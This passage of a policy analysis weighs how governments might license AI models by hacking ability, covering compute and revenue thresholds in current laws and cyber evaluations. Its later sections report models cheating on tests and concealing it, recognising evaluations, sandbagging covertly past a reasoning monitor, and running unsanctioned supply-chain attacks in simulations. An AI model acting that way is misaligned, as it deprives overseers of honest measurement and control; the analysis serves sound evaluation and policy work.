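An intrusion of this kind into a foreign military network would be hard to explain. The victim might trace it to American servers and reasonably suspect the American government while the developer was still working out what its AI agents had done.

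### Hardening the target

A state could secure its command systems directly, without regulating civilian models. Good defences, such as a call-back procedure, work whatever tool the attacker uses, and they also work against a stray AI agent. Most of the weaknesses GAO described were the government's own responsibility.

The United States has adopted much of this approach. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was signed on 2 June. Section 2 gave the Committee on National Security Systems 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems, a legal category that includes many military and intelligence networks. The Secretary of War had the same deadline for his department's systems. The Treasury, working with the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, had to form a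 clearinghouse in which government and industry would look for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and decide which to patch first. Participation by companies is voluntary. The section sets deadlines for starting this work, but it does not set a security standard for military networks or a date for meeting one.

Armed forces fix software slowly, partly for good reasons. A faulty patch in a missile could be catastrophic. Officials from one programme told GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch could take months. Some deployed systems can only receive updates when they return to particular places. There was no such reason for other delays. Testers found that one programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities identified in an earlier assessment.

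Replacing the old systems takes longer still. The Pentagon's largest weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO's 2026 assessment. Until the old systems are replaced, new equipment often has to connect to them, and their weaknesses can put it at risk. In *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a July letter to the Secretary, GAO was still asking for guidance on how the Navy should write cybersecurity requirements into its weapons contracts. GAO also reports that in May 2025 the Secretary ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office to cut its workforce, which may leave it less able to find faults.

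Slow repair makes hardening more difficult, but it does not necessarily make licensing a better option. Delaying a model's release by a few months would help a software company that can fix its products quickly, but a weapon programme that needs years to replace its software would be nearly as exposed at the end of the delay as at the beginning. To protect such a programme by restricting models, a government would have to withhold them for years and stop anyone else from releasing an equivalent.

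Defenders also want capable models, because a model that can find a weakness for an attacker can find it for the owner, who has the source code and permission to look. The order directs CISA to help agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and local utilities, obtain security tools. Where appropriate, these include "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the government sets in a classified process. The order does not include an estimate of how much these models would help. The benefit could be large for software that its owner can update overnight, but it will be smaller for a missile system, where finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. Withholding a model from everyone would also deny it to these defenders, which is a reason to consider giving them access first.

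Isolated nuclear networks are the best candidates for hardening. The government owns them, controls what connects to them and can keep an older link as a backup when it installs a new one. It can also protect its wider military networks. It can change default passwords and read the warning logs without delay, but redesigning an old system might have to wait for a new generation of weapons.

The other layers depend on civilian suppliers. A defence ministry can pay for a second satellite service, put security terms in its contracts and keep official business off personal phones, but it cannot configure Viasat's network or repair SharePoint. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the US military increasingly relies on commercial satellites. Briefly delaying the release of a model that is unusually good at hacking would help these layers most, because many suppliers can send out a fix soon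 after they learn of a flaw. This is a better reason for the government to control releases than disinformation is, provided the model finds flaws that attackers could not easily have found without it.

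## Deciding which models are covered

A government that wants to delay the release of models that are unusually good at hacking needs a rule for identifying them. A legislature could define them by the computing power used to train them, by their test results, or by the size of the company that makes them. It could also let an official decide which models are covered.

*California SB 53* (2025, AGORA copy), the state's law on frontier models, sets out some of what a good definition needs. A state department must review the law's definitions by January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A licensing law would also have to identify the models that are actually dangerous, and the definitions that do this best are the hardest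 to apply early.

### The thresholds in current law

| Law | Measure | Figure | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California SB 53 | Training compute, then revenue | 10^26 FLOP; $500 million a year | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Training compute, then revenue | 10^26 FLOP; $500 million a year | Takes effect in January 2027 |
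| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Training compute, then revenue | 10^26 FLOP; $500 million a year | Registration from January 2027; safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability in classified tests | Not public | In force, but voluntary for developers |

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the unit of training compute. The state figures come from the text of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, or starts to, must publish basic facts about it on release and report serious incidents. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, the developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Illinois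 also requires a yearly outside audit.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. It also does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

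The EU figure is ten times lower, so it covers more models. Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model above that figure is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the figure less exactly, as the threshold for general-purpose models.

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to develop the classified tests and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. The order contains no compute figure.

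### What a compute threshold counts

Training compute is attractive to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common approximation is:

compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words the model learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when training computes a correction. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the formula includes only the active ones.

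Training a model with 49 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × 49 billion × 30 trillion, or about 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 12 percent below the EU threshold and less than a tenth of the American states' threshold. The model could still be highly capable, because the formula leaves out data quality, the training method and inactive parameters.

The result also depends on which stages of training the developer includes. Most of the computation has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and, increasingly, its ability to reason. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) cite industry estimates that post-training takes 10 to 20 percent of the total. If the 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP in the example covers only pretraining, the full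 count is 9.8 × 10^24 at the low end of that range, just under the EU threshold, and 1.1 × 10^25 at the high end, which is over it.

**Fine-tuning** means training an existing model further, usually on a small amount of specialised material. All three state laws add this computation to the original total, but it rarely adds much. Fine-tuning the example model on 10 billion tokens would take about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.03 percent of the original training. If those tokens were worked examples of hacking, the model might become noticeably better at hacking while its total stayed almost the same.

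Someone who fine-tunes another company's large model may escape the state laws altogether. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power to train a model. A small firm that fine-tunes a finished model uses far less. The Illinois wording is less clear about fine-tuning.

**Distillation** means training a smaller model on a larger one's output so that it gains some of the larger model's skill. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens of such output would take about 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the states' threshold. The state laws do not mention distillation. They count earlier training toward the threshold when a developer modifies an existing model, but a distilled model is a new one, so the larger model's training probably does not count.

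**Extra computation at the time of use** is outside the count because it is not training. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed an earlier bill with a 10^26 threshold, OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through a problem at length before answering and got better results when given more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. Running many copies of a model at once doesn't change the training count either, so the count is the same for one copy as for the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face.

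A developer close to the threshold has some room to choose a favourable way of counting computation. If a training run fails and resumes from a saved copy, the repeated work might or might not count. The same is true of computation used to generate artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that these questions have answers, but that states could settle them differently and companies could exploit the differences. Regulators might then have to inspect training records to find out whether a model exceeds the threshold, at considerable cost and with little gain in safety.

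A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. Only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP in mid-2026, but analysts cited by Crowell & Moring project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A licensing agency with this threshold could spend most of its time on models well behind the frontier. Legislators tried to limit the problem by adding a cost test. New York's original trigger required compute costs above $100 million as well as 10^26 operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The computation needed to meet a cost test rises with the frontier, since $100 million buys more each year, but the test makes efficient models even easier to miss.

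### Testing for the danger itself

A capability threshold avoids many of these problems because it is based on what a model can do. A small model that can break into a well-defended network is covered, however little computation its training took.

If coverage depends on testing a model's abilities, a developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars before it learns that it needs a licence. Testing during training gives an earlier warning, but abilities are hard to measure while they are still changing. Even a finished model may perform much better after someone connects it to the right software tools.

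Capability triggers also give developers a reason to avoid discovering dangerous abilities. If finding one brings a company under the law, the company can stay exempt by testing less or testing badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public depends on the large developers for most of what it knows about their models. A law would therefore have to specify who must test, using some criterion other than capability.

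The dangerous ability also needs a definition. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) propose a definition of "AI weaponization" that covers both the intentional use of an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm and any system with an immediate capability to cause such harm or materially help with it. They want regulators to measure this with regularly updated tests that cover data and algorithms as well as computing power.

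Their definition has the advantage of covering both cyberattacks and propaganda. But almost any chatbot can help write targeted propaganda, so an agency would have to decide how much help is too much before it could use the definition for licensing. Cyber capability is easier to define this way, because a tester can see whether the model got into the system.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of individual models. For example, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and it does not represent the government's position.

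Supporters of a spending threshold defend it partly on practical grounds. Five to ten American firms develop frontier models, and this group changes much more slowly than the technology. A company knows its budget before it trains a model, and officials without a technical background can understand its accounts. A high threshold also exempts small companies.

The other part of the argument concerns dangers that do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign state steal a valuable training method, fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems, or use a powerful model internally without releasing it. The Hugging Face attack is a good example, because a regulator with authority over the company could have set rules for the experiments that led to the attack, whether or not each model crossed a threshold.

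A company could try to stay under the limit by spreading its spending over several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with similar tricks in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and an attempt would be fairly obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier. The state laws close the simplest version of this loophole by adding affiliates' revenue to the company's own.

Whether a test measures revenue or spending also affects which developers it covers. New York first defined large developers by compute and then switched to California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Under a revenue test, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could train a frontier model and still avoid the heavier duties, whereas a test based on research spending would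 cover it.

Neither test catches a small company with a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models that are from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and may require another law. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept this objection. They say that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, regulating the largest firms will still be necessary but may not be enough. They have no very good answer for the rest, but they recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

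Their proposal would also need an addition before it could be used to license releases. They argue that regulating companies avoids the question of when an altered model becomes a new one, because a company can report on all its systems at regular intervals. That works for disclosure, but a licensing agency has to decide which releases need its approval, and developers change their models constantly. The agency could adapt a rule that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest for disclosure, and require approval for any decision likely to increase capability substantially, whatever the company calls the result.

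### Leaving the choice to an official

An official can respond to developments that a statute did not anticipate. If a small model turned out to be very good at hacking, the official could designate it the same week, while a legislature might need a year to change a compute threshold. The executive order combines designation and testing. The NSA director sets the threshold, and classified tests show whether a model meets it. Developers can ask for a determination while a model is under development.

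Secret tests have the advantage that a company can't easily train a model to score just below a threshold it doesn't know. The order weakens this advantage somewhat by allowing the agencies to share their assessments with developers. But secrecy also prevents a developer from working out for itself whether its model is covered, and outsiders from checking whether the government treats rival companies alike. Such a system would do poorly on California's test of external verifiability.

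The easiest way to avoid designation under the order is not to take part, because the framework in Section 3 is voluntary. The section expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. A licensing law could make participation compulsory, but the official's discretion would then matter much more, because a designation could keep a product off the market.

Export controls show how quickly an administration can change such decisions. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting exports of advanced chips and trained models, and within four months it announced it would rescind them. In December the government allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to approved customers in China for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that the rules were easy to bargain away because the government had never defined the harm they were meant to prevent. The executive order does better,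 since it names cyber capability. But it does not require the NSA director to publicly explain a change in the threshold, so companies could lobby for a higher one without outsiders noticing.

### Which trigger suits which danger

Breaking into a computer system takes programming, planning and persistence, so models with better general abilities should usually be better at it. The o1 example partly supports this, because a general improvement in reasoning also improved coding. Smaller models can also gain coding ability quickly. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in coding a few months later.

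For cyberattacks, research spending or training compute could determine which developers must submit their models, and a capability test could determine which of those models need a licence. This would catch many of the models that first reach a new level of hacking ability. It would be less reliable for smaller models that catch up later, but missing those matters less because a short delay is mainly useful before anyone has the ability. An official could have a limited power to call in a smaller model when there was evidence against it, and would publish the reasons where secrecy allowed.

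Gupta and Reddie would object that any filter based on compute misses small specialised systems. They point out that Ukraine's armed forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on modest hardware. They also describe *Zhousidun*, a Chinese dataset for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. These examples are good evidence that a weapon does not need a frontier model. They matter less for civilian licensing, because a drone's targeting software is a military product and does not help anyone hack a command network. A small model built for hacking would be a stronger counterexample, and the power to call in models is meant for that case.

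Compute and company size are poor criteria for deciding which models to cover for disinformation risk, because voice cloning needs neither a frontier model nor a large seller. The state laws would miss a voice-cloning program even if its training used an enormous amount of compute. They apply only to models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A program that only copies voices might meet the first condition, but it doesn't meet the other two.

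The state laws also define "catastrophic risk" in a way that leaves out much of what worries Chaudhry and Klein. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition does not cover deceiving a government, or a cyberattack on a command system if a person directs the model throughout. A licensing law that copied these definitions would cover many of the models that pose a cyberattack risk to command systems, but it would have their developers look for the wrong dangers.

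For disinformation, a better trigger is what the product does, such as imitating a real person's voice or face, but the law would have to be narrow. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a 2025 Texas bill that tried to regulate AI by its use in important decisions. They think it could have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. A rule for voice and face imitation could avoid that by placing the duties on the companies that sell the tools rather than their ordinary customers.

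## Testing a model for cyber-offence capability

If a government licenses models by their hacking ability, someone has to measure that ability before release. Testers have four main ways to do it. They can set the model short puzzles, have it look for flaws in real software, let it attack a simulated network from start to finish, or run a trial that compares people who have the model with people who don't. The tests become more realistic in roughly that order, and also slower and more expensive.

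### Puzzles and real software

In these puzzles, called capture-the-flag challenges, testers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to break in and find it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 narrow cyber tasks in four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In 2023 the best models could handle apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience, AISI reports. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

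Puzzles are cheap to run and easy to score, so a licensing agency could use them to decide which models need a closer look. A model that fails at the apprentice level is very unlikely to carry out a whole attack alone. A high score is less informative, because each puzzle isolates one skill and a real attack requires many skills in the right order. The puzzles also stop distinguishing between models once the best ones solve nearly all of them. OpenAI retired its own set for this reason, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

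ExploitBench, a public benchmark, tests models on real software. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the source code, a short description of the bug and the fix, and must write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack the program. Scorers give partial credit for intermediate steps, and full credit if any of five attempts ends with the model running code of its own choosing. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100 percent.

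Astra's recall of published flaws may have inflated that score. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it recalled. So OpenAI built a private version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. Astra still took control much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

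Irregular, an outside company, found a similar jump. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which the model gets a goal and some current off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no planted flaw. Astra succeeded at 63 percent of the easy tasks and 30 percent of the medium ones, compared with 14 percent and 15 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cyber-offence tests are the most useful tests for deciding whether to delay a release, because testers can count the previously unknown flaws a model finds and estimate how long skilled people, or an older model, would have needed to find them. Suppliers can also fix those flaws. But a browser flaw may only get an attacker into one official's computer, and the attacker still has to get from there to a more important system.

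### The Last Ones

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI says its ranges consist of computers, services and weaknesses that an attacker who already has access to the network must get through in sequence.

One test, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must map the network, exploit vulnerable machines, steal login details, move between machines and work out how an unfamiliar program functions. The attack has 32 steps, which scorers group into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The model works alone and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

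AISI has a second range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of system that runs physical machinery. The May results below come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Reported | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
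| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Partial progress matters too. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, but its average run got halfway through.

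Mythos Preview's April failure on Cooling Tower, an industrial test, showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck on the ordinary office-computing parts.

### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts is a small sample. Suppose that each attempt has the same true chance of success, p. After x successes in n attempts, a standard 95 percent interval (the Wilson interval) contains every value of p for which:

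|x/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For three successes in ten, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 60 percent. An agency that saw this result could not tell whether the model succeeds one time in nine or more often than not. For six in ten, the interval is about 31 to 83 percent. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, with a true success rate near 50 percent, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

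Ten failures are not very reassuring either. The highest success rate that is still compatible with them, at 95 percent confidence, is the solution to:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

This gives a p of about 26 percent. Testers would need 59 attempts without a success to be equally confident that the true rate is below 5 percent, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1 percent.

Low success rates matter because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. The attempts would not be independent if the model always failed at the same step because it lacked one skill, or if the first failure alerted the defenders. So the calculation fits an attacker who attacks 50 different contractors better than one who attacks the same military network 50 times.

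The result also depends on how long testers let the model work. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. An agency would have to base its limit on what a serious attacker could afford, and a foreign intelligence service could afford a lot.

### How quickly results go out of date

AISI also estimates how quickly models' hacking ability is growing. It measures each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

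In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI does not know whether these results mark a faster trend or a one-off jump.

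The direction of the trend is clearer than its exact speed. Leaving out any single model would only have moved the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5 months. But just six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human completion times for them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI capped it at 2.5 million tokens per task, so the suite can no longer measure the upper limit of the model's ability.

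A test certificate would therefore soon be out of date. In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which found that models consistently failed puzzles that required long planning or complex reverse engineering. The finding was probably correct for the models they tested, which were available by the end of January, but by April a newer model had finished The Last Ones. A developer can also improve a model without renaming it, as with the two versions of Mythos Preview, so an agency that tested only new products could miss the change.

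### Trials with people

The tests described so far all measure what a model can do alone. Liu and colleagues separate this danger from "uplift", in which a model helps a person carry out an attack. They use capture-the-flag puzzles to estimate uplift, because the puzzles correspond to the separate technical skills an attacker needs. The estimate is rough because the model solves the puzzles itself, so its score doesn't show whether a novice could follow its advice or whether an expert would save time by asking for it.

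A trial could measure uplift directly. Testers would recruit people of similar skill, assign them at random to work with or without the new model, and compare how many in each group broke into a target and how long they took. The group without the new model should have the best alternative available to attackers, such as an older model or a freely downloadable one. Otherwise the trial would exaggerate what a licence could prevent.

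Such a trial would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30 to 60 percent. Recruiting that many students is feasible. But the people most likely to attack a command system are skilled hackers working for a foreign state, and recruiting 80 people of comparable skill for several weeks would be difficult and expensive. An agency could reasonably save these trials for models that had already done well on real software and cyber ranges.

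### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model has "Critical" cyber capability if it can do either of two things. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A hardened system is built or configured to resist attack.

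OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model at this level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The strongest evidence came from work by experts. Astra built a chain of exploits that took over a hardened browser when it opened a web page file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

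This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. It is weaker evidence about attacks on whole networks, although Irregular's multi-stage scenarios provide some evidence there. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59 percent of attempts on average.

A licensing agency could not simply copy the threshold, because OpenAI does not define how many systems count as "many", and reasonable examiners could disagree about what is "hardened". Such vagueness is common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies and gave each less than 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. A company can use its own judgment to resolve such questions,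 but an agency that wants to refuse a licence needs a rule that would survive a legal challenge from the company, such as a set number of working exploits against a fixed list of products.

A model's ability to carry out an attack is also different from its tendency to do so. On 28 September AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that the target will later install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

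OpenAI's own test had suggested the opposite. It gave both models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. Both results may be accurate, because the two tests presented different temptations. But an agency that had seen only OpenAI's result would have concluded that Astra was the safer model to leave unsupervised.

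### Why a range differs from a command system

AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has been given access, but cannot say whether the model could attack a well-defended one. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a post by the UK's technology ministry and its National Cyber Security Centre, likewise warns that synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world performance.

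Military networks also differ from the cyber ranges because some of their equipment is classified, so a model has probably never read a manual for it. The ranges start the model inside the network, so a model that completed The Last Ones in ten out of ten attempts might still be unable to reach an isolated nuclear system.

Stealth probably matters most against a guarded network, and it may be improving more slowly than other cyber-offence abilities. In Irregular's separate test of stealth, Astra scored 52 percent, the same as its predecessor, even though it was much better at finding and exploiting flaws. AISI plans to build cyber ranges with monitoring and staff who respond to incidents, which would show whether this lag in stealth matters in a long attack.

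A model that fails to break into a test range may still be a danger to command systems. GAO's testers guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, which suggests that some military systems have been easier to break into than a good test range. A real attacker may also be able to use stolen passwords, a bribed technician or specialists who take over when the model gets stuck.

The Last Ones also has a different goal, since it counts as complete when the model has stolen data. Someone who attacks a command system during a crisis may only want to delay a warning or change a ship's position on a map, and might manage it halfway through the 32 steps. The attacker might also cause alarm just by being noticed, whereas a data thief who is detected has failed.

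### What a relevant test would need

Gupta and Reddie argue that regulators should evaluate the conditions in which people use a system as well as its demonstrated performance. For command systems, this means testing on a copy of a military network, with the same software versions and links to satellites and contractors. Trained defenders would be on duty and allowed to disconnect machines.

Testers would start some attempts from the public internet, some from a contractor's account and some from inside the network, to find out which barrier the model can't get past. They would score the effects that matter to a commander, such as a false position on a map or an order that arrives late, and record how soon the defenders noticed. A human team would attack the same network without the model, and again with an older model. For isolated nuclear systems, testers could examine the model's contribution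 separately, for example by checking whether it can find a flaw in an update before the update crosses the air gap.

The copy would have to be completely sealed off. In one AISI exercise on ordinary simulated networks, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

Such a test would have to be secret. An enemy could use an accurate copy of a command network to plan an attack on the original, and even a published score would reveal that an attack is possible. Secrecy also keeps the tasks out of later models' training data. Astra had memorized flaws that helped it on ExploitBench, possibly from its training data.

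The examiners would need security clearances, and outsiders could not check their work. An agency could limit these problems by using public tests on commercial software for most decisions and keeping the secret network for the few models that do very well on those tests. The classified tests under Executive Order 14409 may already include something similar. Before the "Critical" designation, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies to test Astra, but it did not say on what kind of network.

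### When the model cheats or recognises the test

A model can appear more capable than it is by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the computer running the test. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

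AISI reads the records of its tests to stop cheating from inflating the published scores, and knows of no published score that was inflated this way. Reading the records takes time, but asking the model whether it cheated is not a substitute, because models that cheated did not reliably report it. An agency would need the complete record of each attempt, because a score alone would not show how the model got it.

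A model may also recognise a test and act differently, making it appear less capable or better behaved than it is. In 2026, AISI put an AI agent in a sealed environment with some countermeasures, but the agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. On a military range, the task alone could reveal the test, since few ordinary customers ask a model to attack a missile-warning network.

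Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. A monitoring program read the models' written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the program caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. Because the models were following instructions, the result is evidence that Astra could hide an ability, but it does not show that Astra has done so without being told to.

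To reveal hidden ability, testers can give the model extra training that rewards success on similar tasks, or compare its score with those of earlier versions from the same training run. They can also remove clues that the model is being tested from half of the attempts and see whether the results change. A sudden drop on hacking tasks would be suspicious in a model that is otherwise excellent at programming.

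Even with these measures, an agency learns less from a model's failure than from its success. If a model breaks into the copy of the network and the record shows that it didn't cheat, the agency knows that the model can do it. If the model fails, the cause may be inability, a low token limit, bad luck or sandbagging. Before approving a model that fails, the agency should therefore check that its scores on simpler hacking tasks are low enough to make inability a plausible explanation.

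## Testing a model for disinformation risk

Disinformation is harder to test for than hacking. It succeeds only when somebody believes it or acts on it, so examiners have to test people as well as the model. They could measure four things:

1. Volume and cost: how much usable false content one operator can make in an hour, and at what price.
2. Realism: how often people take the output for a genuine recording, article or person.
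3. Persuasive effect: how far people change their opinions or behaviour after dealing with the model, compared with similar people who did not.
4. Campaign ability: whether the model can run many accounts for weeks while a platform tries to find and remove them.

A tool can be good at one of these and useless at another. A voice-cloning program may imitate a minister convincingly but can't plan a campaign, and a chatbot that argues well still needs accounts and an audience.

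The danger of escalation also depends on something that laboratories don't control, which is whether the content reaches and misleads the people who make military decisions. A rough formula shows why this matters:

bad decisions = N × r × s × a

The number of bad decisions caused by fakes is N × r × s × a, where N is the number of fakes, r is the share that reach an official or analyst, s is the share of those that survive checking, and a is the share of the survivors that change a decision. A more capable model can raise N, and more convincing output may raise s and a. But r depends mostly on platforms and officials' habits, and a call-back procedure lowers s. If a new model doubles the number of fakes while better checks stop nine-tenths of those that used to get through, the number of bad decisions falls by 80 percent, assuming r and a stay the same. Officials' attention also limits r,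 since they don't read twice as much when the number of fakes doubles.

### What the persuasion experiments found

Most of the large experiments measure how persuasive models are. Two appeared in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*. In the *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues had Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (summarised in Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues.

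*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro. The points in the table are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Immediate result |
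|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, as reported by Vargiu and Nai | More than 2,300 in the US | Random assignment to a pro-Harris or pro-Trump chatbot | Support for the favoured candidate rose 2 to 3 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 in the UK | People who had no persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on average |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 online | Human persuaders, and a neutral chat | AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points |
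| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 in the UK, US and India | People who read one-sided information cards | More belief change than the cards on policy and finance, mixed on health |

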